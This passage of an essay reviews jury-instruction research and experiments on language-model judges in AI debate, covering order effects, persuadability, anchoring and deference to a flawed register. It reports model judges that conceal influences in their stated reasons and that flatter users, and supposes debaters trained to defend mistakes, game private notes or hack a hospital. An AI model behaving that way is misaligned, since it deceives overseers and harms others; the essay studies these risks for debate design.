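Some versions of the instructions have worked better. Pawlenko and colleagues (2013) used 24 slides to teach 293 students about eyewitness reliability before they read about a murder trial. With standard instructions instead of the slides, about 30% convicted whether the identification was strong or weak. After the slides, 55% convicted in the strong case and 16% in the weak one. The slides made the students more willing to trust good evidence and less willing to trust bad evidence.

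Jones and Penrod borrowed features of those slides to revise New Jersey's instruction in *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* (2018). The revised version was shorter, was not tailored to the case, and prompted jurors to consider how each factor affects accuracy (Jones, 2015, *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification*). Jurors who received it paid more attention to viewing conditions than those who received no eyewitness instruction. The original instruction again had no effect on jurors' decisions.

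Helm compared a plain warning with what she calls a training direction, which described research on false memories and gave examples. She gave 411 people in Britain one of the directions or none, then had them read about a murder case with either strong or weak evidence. In the strong case, two witnesses independently named the defendant straight away. In the weak case, one witness identified him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first witness. All eight memory experts who read the weak case would have acquitted.

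The training direction reduced convictions in the weak case from 41.2% to 23.5% and left them almost unchanged in the strong case, at 73.3% compared with 72.1%. This is close to the ideal pattern, but the difference between the direction's effects on the two cases was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.096). The plain warning did not significantly change verdicts.

Giving reasons also worked in a larger experiment on witness confidence. People tend to trust a witness who sounds certain in court, even if the witness was unsure at the police lineup. *Sensitizing Jurors to Eyewitness Confidence Using "Reason-Based" Judicial Instructions* (Garrett, Crozier et al., 2023) tested instructions in which a judge briefly explained why jurors should rely on the witness's confidence at the lineup. In the second study, with 2,911 people, jurors who heard these reasons as a direct instruction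 were better at telling more reliable witnesses from less reliable ones.

Recent tests have had mixed results. *Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt* (2025) found that warnings had no effect on jurors' perceptions. In *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, a national sample of 1,684 people gave the most weight to a witness's confidence in court and did not respond to the instructions they heard. *Keep It Simple* found that parts of New Jersey's instruction made people rely less on courtroom confidence, but simple directions from an expert helped more.

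Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers presented the cases. Pawlenko, Helm, and Jones and Penrod used written cases, while most of the tests that found no gain in sensitivity used videos. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jones and Penrod tested the original and revised instructions with the same transcript, and only the revised instructions helped. The instructions that worked generally explained why a factor matters or prompted jurors to apply it, instead of only warning them to be careful.

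Most of these experiments use invented witnesses, so researchers have to decide which identifications should be believed. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, avoided that problem by filming real people who had watched a staged theft and then tried to pick out the thief. Another 487 people each watched two correct and two mistaken identifications, without knowing how many were correct. On average, they recognised 78% of the correct identifications and 63% of the mistaken ones.

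Some participants had first read a warning that confident witnesses can be wrong. Others read how often witnesses are right at low, moderate and high confidence (about 65%, 75% and 95%). Neither instruction significantly changed accuracy on correct or mistaken identifications. The warning seemed to help people spot mistaken identifications but made them worse at recognising correct ones, as would happen if it made them more sceptical of all identifications.

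### Testing guidelines for a debate judge

Designers of AI debates already give their judges instructions like these. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used a panel of six AI judges, two copies each of three language models, to decide 60 debates on policy questions. Prasad and Nguyen told the judges to consider only the substance of the arguments, disregarding style and "rhetorical flourishes", to hold both sides to the same burden of proof, and not to use outside knowledge. Arizona's jurors, by contrast, were told to use their common sense and experience.

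The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, and Prasad and Nguyen could not explain why. They did not rely on the verdicts for their main findings. These results don't show whether the instruction on style worked, because they did not report results from judges without it and the policy questions had no known right answers.

A proper test of a guideline on eloquence needs debates in which the more eloquent side is right and debates in which it is wrong. Suppose a judge without any guideline picks the eloquent side 80% of the time when that side is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the two kinds of debate are equally common, the judge is correct 65% of the time. The table shows how the guideline might change these results.

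| Effect of the guideline | Picks eloquent side when it is right | Picks eloquent side when it is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Scepticism | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 35% | 72.5% |

A designer who tested the guideline only on debates that the eloquent side should lose would see accuracy rise from 50% to 65% and might adopt it. But the judge's scepticism would lower accuracy by the same amount on debates that the eloquent side should win.

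The effect of scepticism also depends on how often the eloquent side is right. True answers may be easier to defend well, so suppose the eloquent side is right in 80% of debates. The judge without a guideline would then be correct 74% of the time, and scepticism would reduce that to 65%. If the eloquent side were right in only 20% of debates, scepticism would raise accuracy from 56% to 65%. Designers may not know which kind of debate will be more common in use, so they should report results separately for debates where the eloquent side is right and debates where it is wrong.

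To build such a test, a designer could take questions with known answers and have a model write a plain and an eloquent version of each argument, using the same claims and evidence. Each question would appear twice, once with the eloquent version supporting the correct answer and once with it supporting the wrong one. People should check that the eloquent version doesn't add a new argument, or judges would lose points for noticing it.

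The wording of the guideline should also be tested. "Beware of eloquence" resembles the plain warnings that did little for jurors. A closer equivalent of Helm's training direction would explain that a fluent summary can hide a missing step, give an example, and have the judge find the passage that supports each important claim. Guidelines that sound harmless should be tested in the same way. Prasad and Nguyen's prompt favours specific evidence such as statistics and named examples, but when a debate has no record to check them against, that advice could lead the judge to reward a debater who invents a precise figure.

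Papailiou and colleagues suggest that trial judges could leave out the lineup warning when the police followed good procedures. Similarly, a program in an AI debate could warn the judge only when a quotation fails to match its source. Jurors may have read too much into a general warning, but this warning would identify a real fault. Nobody has a comparable program for detecting misleading eloquence, and warnings based on guesswork could turn the judge against one side without good reason.

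The opposing debater could give the warning instead. In research described by Papailiou and colleagues, an expert called by one side made jurors more sensitive, while a neutral expert made them only more sceptical, perhaps because jurors examine a partisan's claims more carefully. Jones and colleagues found scepticism after expert testimony too, so it is uncertain whether a partisan source works better. Designers could test this by giving some debate judges a criticism of an argument as a guideline and others the same criticism as part of the opponent's reply.

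## Whether language-model judges need and follow such rules

Nearly all the evidence on courtroom rules comes from studies of people, but the judge in an AI debate is often a language model. A rule against emotional appeals would add little if such appeals didn't affect the model's verdicts. Those verdicts might also depend on details that no juror would notice, and the model might be better or worse than jurors at following an instruction to disregard something.

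### Sympathy and emotional appeals

In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, sympathy for a defendant swayed 31 US federal judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case, an appeal against a war crimes conviction, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An earlier ruling supported the conviction in some versions and reversal in others. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal, a difference that had no bearing on the legal question.

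The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the earlier ruling had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It was about 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the earlier ruling favoured reversal, and how sympathetic the defendant was made no significant difference. Law students had also followed the ruling and ignored sympathy, so the pattern isn't unique to machines.

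Repeated runs show only how consistently one model behaves, so Posner and Saran also tested others. Four of these, all from 2025, could read every document in full: GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each decided the case at two randomness settings, and sympathy affected the decisions in four of the eight tests. It helped the defendant with Llama 4 Scout at both settings and with GPT-4.1 at one, and it hurt him with Gemini 2.5 Pro at one. It had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro at either setting.

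GPT-4o read summaries of the longest documents, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have left out the sympathetic details. That seems unlikely, because they report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

Small changes to the task also affected GPT-4o's decisions. When the researchers told it to take sympathy into account, it still didn't favour the sympathetic defendant, but it stopped following the earlier ruling. When they asked it to assess the decision as a legal scholar, it endorsed the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic. So a designer can't assume that a model that ignores a distraction under one prompt will ignore it under another. A model that isn't swayed by sympathy may also still be swayed by presentation. In the firearms study, GPT-4o convicted more often when the expert added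 an empty phrase about certainty.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested emotional appeals on newer models. It used 500 disputed criminal cases, with statements in which defendants expressed remorse or justified what they had done. GPT-5.4 wrote most of this material. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and decided each case with and without the statement. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini, from 2024, to 2026 models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

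Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. When verdicts did change, the statement often backfired, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a milder verdict in 7.9% of cases and a harsher one in 13.7%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 8.8% and 9.0%. Random variation between runs could also produce such a near-even split.

A harsher verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, because the statements contained admissions and explanations as well as emotion. Some simulated jurors cited a defendant's own admission as a reason to convict. Isolating the effect of emotion would require a second version of each statement that gives the same facts in flat wording.

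Wu also found that a statement helped more when the defendant's background suited the politics assigned to the juror. This fit predicted the models' reactions more consistently than a lawyer's ratings of how moving or remorseful the statement was. Designers of AI debates can avoid this bias by not giving the judge a persona.

### The order of evidence and early opinions

A debate judge has to read one side before the other. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the order affects the judgments of GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version). The models read six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. They rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or also halfway through. The table compares their final ratings with those of 120 people in an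 earlier experiment, who included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

| Who rated, and how often | Guilt evidence first | Guilt evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, once | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, twice | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, once | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, twice | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, once | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, twice | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

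People and models gave more weight to whatever came last, and an early rating strengthened this order effect in both. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, at roughly a third of the human effect or less.

Instructions did little to reduce the order effect, which remained under every prompt Bessis and colleagues tried with GPT-4o. Telling the model to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points. Telling it to act as a legal expert, or to be ready to justify its rating, made no reliable difference.

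These results suggest that the debater who speaks last has an advantage, and that asking the judge for a probability after every round, as Michael and colleagues did in the hidden-story debates, could increase it. Designers can show two copies of a judge the opening statements in opposite orders if the debaters wrote them without seeing each other's, but they can't reorder later turns because those reply to earlier ones.

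### Whether the better advocate wins

A debate judge who followed only the merits would not be swayed by the debaters' relative skill. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far models fall short of this standard. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each had at least one dissenting judge, which they treated as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

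Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o from 2024, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty judge configurations then read the facts and one argument for each side, with the two arguments always written by different advocates, and chose a winner. The judges were mostly models from 2025, and many were tested with both more and less reasoning before they answered.

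The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the arguments never influenced the judge. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is |*m*₁ − *m*₂|/2*n*. It is zero when they win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25.

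Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

Chance inflates the averages slightly, because the "stronger" advocate in a pair is the one that won more often. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 54%, not 50%. The lowest figure, 58%, is therefore only about four percentage points above chance, although Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant effect for every judge.

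Nobody knows the correct answers to these appeals, so the experiment can't show whether better advocates made the decisions more or less accurate. Debates between two copies of one model would remove most of the difference in skill, but one answer may still be easier to argue for, whichever is true.

A bad judge can also have a low persuadability score. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when it did minimal reasoning. It may have held firm views, or it may have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones and chosen more or less at random.

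Suttle and Lillis tested whether the order of the two sides affected the verdict by repeating the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order reversed. The reversal changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, above the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss. Three of the 20 judges consistently favoured the side they read first, and five favoured the side they read second.

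Some decisions would change between runs even if the arguments stayed in the same order. When the judges decided the cases without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time in its higher-reasoning configuration. At that rate, two runs can disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the 11% of its decisions that changed when the order was reversed may be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time with more reasoning, so noise would explain changes in at most 6% of its decisions, but reversing the order changed 18%. A better comparison would repeat each prompt unchanged, with the arguments included, because judges may be less consistent once both sides have made a good argument.

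Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion. Each judge first decided a case without arguments, then read GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its answer 82% of the time, which suggests that its low score with two advocates did not come from firm views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning changed its answer only 11% of the time, but this rose to 55% when the prompt also showed its earlier answer, which made the argument look like a user's objection.

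The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They think hearing two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, because there is no single user's view to agree with. The problem could return if the judge announces a provisional view and only one debater replies.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

An advocate may win by raising a point the judge would otherwise miss, or by presenting the same points more attractively. Only the new point gives the judge more information, so debate designers want to know which influences model judges more. Suttle and Lillis studied this question in several ways.

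Some advocates received a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If content decides the outcome, the summary should narrow the gap between weak and strong advocates. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 judge configurations, but never by a statistically significant amount.

Suttle and Lillis then had copies of the same advocate argue against each other, giving only one copy the summary. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, taking between 51% and 68% of trials, though only one of these results was significant by itself. A fair coin would land heads eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time, and they take this as clear evidence that content has some effect. But the calculation treats the match-ups as independent, and the eight match-ups used only two advocates and four judges.

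Another comparison relied on the assumption that models have learned more American law than Irish law. A judge that responds to legal content should then be more sensitive to differences in quality in the American cases. Judges were more persuadable in the American cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the variation between countries was significant in only 13. There were also only five cases from each country, and they may have differed in other ways.

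Human ratings provided little support for the model judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose which in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their judgments are a weak standard, but the model judges may have responded to something that lawyers don't value.

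The number of arguments also had some effect. The side that made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time with all four configurations of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, as judge. With Gemini 3 Pro, that side won only 43% to 45% of the time. A limit on the number of points might therefore correct a bias in one judge but not help with another.

Together, these tests suggest that legal content has some influence, but they can't separate its influence from that of style. Separating the two would require arguments that make the same points in both plain and eloquent wording, like those proposed for testing a guideline on eloquence.

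### Influences that model judges do not mention

A judge's explanation may not reveal an improper influence. In Posner and Saran's experiment, sympathy swayed the human judges, but neither they nor GPT-4o mentioned it in their reasons.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) looked for such silence directly in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. In the prompt, they labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels without changing the answers.

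On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, it changed how often Claude 3 Haiku did so by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates. An old date can be a fair reason to doubt a factual answer, but it has little bearing on the quality of a story.

On the factual questions, two open models mentioned the dates more often, Gemma 3 in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, but the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, Gemma 3 never mentioned the dates and Qwen3 did so only 5% of the time, though the labels still influenced both models' choices.

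Marioriyad and colleagues also labelled answers as written by a human, an AI or an unknown author. The models tended to prefer answers with the human label, but at most 2% of their explanations mentioned authorship. An explanation that omits a forbidden argument is therefore no evidence that the argument had no effect.

### A warning to disregard earlier scores

Developers often use a model to grade the same work repeatedly as another model revises it, and the earlier grade may still be in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier grade affects the new one. They added a short note to the prompt that identified the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. They chose this score at random from values below the pass mark of 4 out of 5.

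Seven of the eight models gave the 20 texts a lower average score with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, lowered their scores by 0.71 and 0.41 points respectively. The other models dated from 2024 and early 2025. The scores from one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested an instruction to disregard, though only on GPT-4.1. They told the model to ignore any earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details, because these were there for tracking and "MUST NOT influence your judgment". The model scored one summary about relativity many times and labelled 219 business messages. People had already determined the right category for each message, and the note showed the model a wrong one.

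| Task | Warning | No earlier verdict shown | Earlier verdict shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the summary | No | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Average score for the summary | Yes | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Messages labelled correctly, out of 219 | No | 167 | 150 | −17 |
| Messages labelled correctly, out of 219 | Yes | 163 | 163 | 0 |

The warning did not reduce the shift on the summary, but it removed an average accuracy loss of 7.8 percentage points in the labelling task.

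The result for the summary depends on which comparison is used. By the residual-effect measure used for jurors, about half of the shift remained, because the warned model's score of 4.04 is roughly midway between 3.82 with the unwarned note and 4.25 without the note. But the warning also raised the score by a quarter of a point when there was no note. It therefore moved the score closer to the correct value by making the model more generous, not by making it disregard the note. Jury experiments with the usual three groups would miss this because no group hears the warning without the evidence.

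In the labelling task, the warned model showed no average loss in accuracy, but the note did change some of its answers. It switched to the wrong label that the note suggested on seven of the 163 messages it had labelled correctly without the note, and changes from wrong to right on other messages cancelled out this loss. With so few messages, the true average loss could still be as high as five percentage points.

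The warning worked less well on another 222 messages, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly. For these, the note showed GPT-4.1 the classifier's wrong label. The note reduced the share of mistakes that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 11.3% without the warning, and from 29.7% to 22.5% with it. These messages were harder, and a classifier's real mistake was probably more likely to mislead GPT-4.1 than a wrong label chosen at random.

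### Why the warning's effects differed

The note gave the summary's earlier score and also implied that the summary had already failed once. Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the new one, but GPT-4.1 still scored the summary lower whenever the note was present. The warning seems to have stopped GPT-4.1 from following the number, but not from counting the note against the summary.

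A separate test on a piece of creative writing fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 gave the piece 5.00 without a note, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included the full note. The lower scores hardly depended on whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

In the labelling task, most of the loss in accuracy probably came from the specific label in the note. A model that stopped following that label would recover most of its accuracy, even if it remained generally suspicious. This is only a plausible reading of the figures, because the tasks also differed in subject and in whether they had a right answer, and one summary can't show how the warning works on other summaries.

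Asking for more reasoning did not help with the summary. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion separately before giving a score, the note lowered the score by 0.63 points, more than it did without any instruction.

### Warnings that explain what is wrong

The warning to GPT-4.1 gave no reason to distrust the earlier scores, which were random. Jurors find it easier to disregard evidence when they learn it is unreliable, and newer models may be similar. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) gave four models a misleading source and tested whether explaining its weakness would help.

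The judges had to check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some conditions they also saw a line from a register that showed whether the cited standard was still in force. The researchers had deleted half the entries from the register, so 24 of the 48 replaced standards were wrongly listed as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

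| Judge | Without the register | With the misleading register line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the documents and could usually spot the problem, but they deferred to the register. Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help.

A warning that the register was incomplete and might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. Describing the line as an unverified note from an automated program also helped these three. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

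The warned judges also raised false alarms again. Some older standards were still in force because a newer document had only updated them. The register described these correctly, but the judges reported some of them as replaced, much as they had without the register. They had become more sceptical of the whole register without getting better at telling where it was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025 and the other three judges from 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. GPT-5.2's steadier ratings show that a bias can shrink between generations, but the register experiment shows that newer models can still defer to a bad source when they have better evidence. Designers therefore need to test the exact model they plan to use, and test again when they replace it.

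### What removal achieves

In the summary experiment, removing the note was the same as never showing it. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test removal separately because it was already their baseline for measuring the warning. Removal eliminates the whole effect by definition, since a model can't react to a score that isn't in its prompt. In the labelling task, removal gave 167 correct labels, compared with 163 under the warning and 150 with neither removal nor a warning.

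Removal did no harm there because random scores and deliberately wrong labels have no value as evidence. But the register was partly correct. Without it, the judges caught more of the errors that its gaps had concealed, but they lost the correct entries that had let them catch nearly every replaced standard and had prevented false alarms. When a source is partly right, either removing it or warning about it can throw away good information, so repairing it is better.

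The guarantee also depends on removing every trace of the improper material. If a screener deletes a debater's improper remark but keeps the opponent's reply, the judge may work out what the remark was. If the deletion leaves a visible gap, the judge may guess what was there, much as mock jurors used a stereotype to fill in the details of a past conviction.

Courts face this problem when they edit one defendant's confession to hide a reference to another defendant. For *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating the evidence was in four scenarios involving redacted confessions. Three 2025 models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, then rated the same evidence while playing jurors who matched the participants' demographic profiles.

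On a ten-point scale, GPT-4.1 missed the human ratings by an average of 2.52 points, Gemini by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. Some error was unavoidable because the human raters disagreed, and always guessing the average human rating would still have missed by 2.03 points. Claude's ratings were 2.34 points too low on average, while Gemini's were 0.81 too high.

These figures measure how well the models imitate people, not whether the models ignore what a redaction hides. But they do show that two models can differ by about three points over how damaging the same edited evidence is, so a designer who tests a redaction on one judge can't assume it will leave the same impression on another.

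Designers of an AI debate can return both debaters to the point just before an improper remark and let them continue from there. This is a cleaner remedy than redaction because no later turn refers to the remark. The designers can then compare the judge's decisions on the new debate and the redacted transcript. They would need to rerun each debate several times, because the debaters may argue differently for reasons unrelated to the remark.

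## Purposes of evidence law that AI debate does not share

O'Keefe's proposal to borrow courtroom rules assumes that those rules survived because they help courts find the truth. A reader of his Effective Altruism Forum post doubted this and suggested that the rules might have evolved to serve the legal system's own purposes, and that the people who changed them could have been wrong about which kinds of evidence lead to mistakes.

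A reply on the forum defended the assumption. The rules' stated aim is to find the truth, the low bar for relevance fits that aim, and most exceptions make sense as corrections for people's imperfect reasoning about probability. The legal system mostly pursues its other goals by other means, such as time limits on lawsuits, which help bring disputes to an end. Privileges, which keep certain confidential conversations out of court, do conflict with finding the truth, so courts interpret them narrowly.

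This answers the reader's doubt about aims but not the doubt about mistakes, since courts seldom find out which verdicts were wrong.

### How exclusion replaced older controls

According to Dufraimont's *Evidence Law and the Jury* (2008), the rules of evidence developed piecemeal, as courts reacted to one problem after another. She draws on the legal historian John Langbein, who links the rules to English judges' loss of power over juries. Until 1670, judges could fine or imprison jurors for acquitting someone the judge thought guilty. For decades after that, a judge could still reject a verdict, question the jurors about their reasons and send them back to reconsider. Judges lost most of these powers between the mid-18th and late 19th centuries, while lawyers came to dominate trials. Because judges could no longer correct a bad verdict, they tried to prevent one by controlling what jurors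 heard.

On this account, exclusion spread because judges had lost their other controls, not because anyone had found that it produced better verdicts. Designers of AI debates still have the older controls. They can ask a debate judge for its reasons, point out that it has misread a quotation, and have it decide again. But Dufraimont notes that punishing jurors for false verdicts assumed that the trial judge somehow knew the right answer. Designers would face the same difficulty whenever the debate judge's error was less obvious than a misread quotation.

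### Rules that give up evidence for other ends

*Binding Hercules* (Wittlin, 2023) sorts the main federal rules of evidence by purpose. Most are meant to improve fact-finding. Others save time or restrain the parties, like the rule that a party must normally produce the original of a document to prove its contents. These purposes carry over easily to AI debate, where word limits save time and a quotation check makes it harder to misreport a source. Other rules serve policies outside the trial, and their counterparts in AI debate are less obvious.

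| What courts exclude | What they hope to encourage | Closest counterpart in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs after an accident, as proof of fault | Prompt repairs | Withdrawing a mistaken claim |
| Statements made in settlement talks | Frank negotiation | Conceding a minor point |
| Confidential talks between lawyer and client | Honesty with one's lawyer | Keeping honest private notes |
| Evidence from illegal searches | Lawful policing | Gathering evidence lawfully |

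Suppose the van company replaced the van's brakes the day after the crash. That is some evidence that the old brakes were bad, but if the cyclist's lawyer could use it to prove fault, companies might put off repairs. A debater faces a similar choice when it finds a mistake in its earlier turn. The judge could reasonably take a correction as a sign that the debater's answer is wrong. But if debaters usually lose after correcting themselves, training will teach them to defend their mistakes. Designers might therefore stop opponents from using a withdrawn claim against the debater who made it, even though this hides some information from the judge.

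The case for private notes is similar. Many models write out their reasoning in notes before they answer. If an opponent could quote those notes, training would probably reward notes that look good to the judge, and developers would learn less from them about how the model reached its argument.

Illegally obtained evidence is easier to deal with. A debater with internet access might find strong evidence by breaking into a hospital's computers. Excluding that evidence would remove the reward for breaking in, but the developer can also penalise the break-in directly, whether or not the debater uses what it found.

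In *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives*, Leubsdorf observes that people often assess evidence rules from the viewpoint of a judge deciding what to admit at trial, which leaves out how a rule affects behaviour before anyone goes to court. In 2001, the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argued that the ban on character evidence makes more sense as a way to influence that behaviour than as an aid to finding the truth.

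An invented example shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose 90% of sued drivers with crash records were careless. A court that always finds against such drivers is right 90% of the time, but they gain nothing there by having been careful. A second court ignores records and relies on evidence from the crash. It finds against 80% of the careless drivers and 20% of the careful ones. It is right only 80% of the time, but being careful cuts a driver's chance of losing from 80% to 20%.

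The same conflict explains why designers might hide a debater's record from the judge during training but show it to someone who only wants the right answer.

### The tilt against convicting the innocent

Criminal courts deliberately accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Sinnott-Armstrong points out in *Which Evidence Law?* that this applies to trial judges sitting alone as well as to juries. They must acquit some defendants they believe are guilty, because their reasons are good but insufficient. Dufraimont adds that the rules of evidence arose partly from judges' efforts to offset the prosecution's advantages.

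For most questions of fact in an AI debate, there is no reason to prefer one kind of error over the other. When one error is much worse, designers can leave the judge's probability unchanged and require a higher threshold before acting on it, as Laudan proposed for convictions. Telling the judge to lean towards the safer answer would make the probability depend partly on how bad a mistake would be, and would give whichever debater argued for that answer an unearned advantage in training.

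### Whether the rules depend on juries

In 1898, the American scholar James Bradley Thayer called the law of evidence "the child of the jury system". Charles McCormick wrote in 1931 that the rules were "absurdly inappropriate" wherever there was no jury. If they were right, an AI debate may not need such rules when its judge is not a group of untrained citizens. Many US judges seem to agree. When they sit without a jury, the federal rules formally apply, but the judges often admit doubtful evidence "for what it is worth".

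Schauer (2006) challenged this view in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, arguing that judges share many of jurors' weaknesses and overestimate their ability to overcome them. The experiments that Wittlin reviews mostly support him. Judges gave character evidence less weight than other people did, but numbers they had just seen still influenced their estimates, and they found past events more predictable once they knew the outcome. *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence* acknowledges that little research compares judges directly with jurors.

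Wittlin also gives figures from two of the experiments by Wistrich and colleagues, in which some judges had to rule on an item of evidence and then decide the case.

| Evidence and decision | Never heard it | Heard and excluded it | Heard and admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man's criminal record: average award | $778,000 | $685,000 | $406,000 |
| Complainant's sexual history: convictions for rape | 49.1% | 20.0% | 7.7% |

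By the measure used for jurors, the residual effect was 25% for the criminal record and 70% for the sexual history. These figures are very rough, because the judges were grouped by their own rulings rather than at random, and only 13 judges admitted the sexual history.

Courts in continental Europe, by contrast, generally admit most evidence and let the judge decide what each item is worth, but the judge has to give reasons. Italian civil courts have no hearsay rule and no ban on character evidence. In a 1997 book comparing the two traditions, Damaška traced the common-law rules to three features of common-law trials: a judge and jury with separate jobs, a single concentrated hearing, and parties who control the evidence. In AI debate, the debaters also control the evidence, but there is usually no one separate from the judge to screen it, and designers can reopen a debate whenever they like.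 Damaška also thought that excluding evidence achieved little when the person who rules on it then decides the case.

Arbitrators, whom parties hire to settle a dispute privately, also work largely without exclusionary rules. In the United States, a court can set aside their decision if they refused to hear important evidence, which encourages them to admit nearly everything. Arbitration's popularity with businesses doesn't show that free admission leads to better decisions, since businesses may choose it for speed or privacy. The survival of the continental system doesn't show this either, since its courts also seldom learn whether they were right.

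However, requiring judges to give reasons may reduce bias. In an experiment by Zhuang Liu that Wittlin describes, Chinese judges read about a woman who had killed one of the people who stole her wallet, and decided whether she had used excessive force. Some also learned that she was a corrupt official and that the stolen money was a bribe. Judges who decided immediately were significantly harsher if they knew about the bribe. Among judges who wrote their reasons first, the difference was not significant.

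Requiring a debate judge to write its reasons first would be easy, but this may work less well for language models, since a similar step did not stop an earlier grade from influencing GPT-4.1.

Some rules may be useful whoever decides the case. Schauer argued that excluding hearsay makes lawyers look for the eyewitness instead. Sinnott-Armstrong replied that a judge sitting without a jury can demand better evidence. Wittlin prefers a rule because the parties know about it before they start looking for evidence. This is also a good reason for a fixed rule in AI debate. A debate judge can ask for a better source only if it realises that one should exist. With a rule that applies throughout training, debaters can learn to look for the clinical trial instead of quoting a news report about it.

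A rule can also help one fact-finder and hurt another. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines jurors who have never seen a victim of abuse testify and who mistake her lowered eyes for a sign of lying. A ban on hearsay might make them less accurate, because it would keep them from judging by a second-hand account instead. An experienced judge who reads her manner correctly might do better with the ban. He admits that this is speculative.

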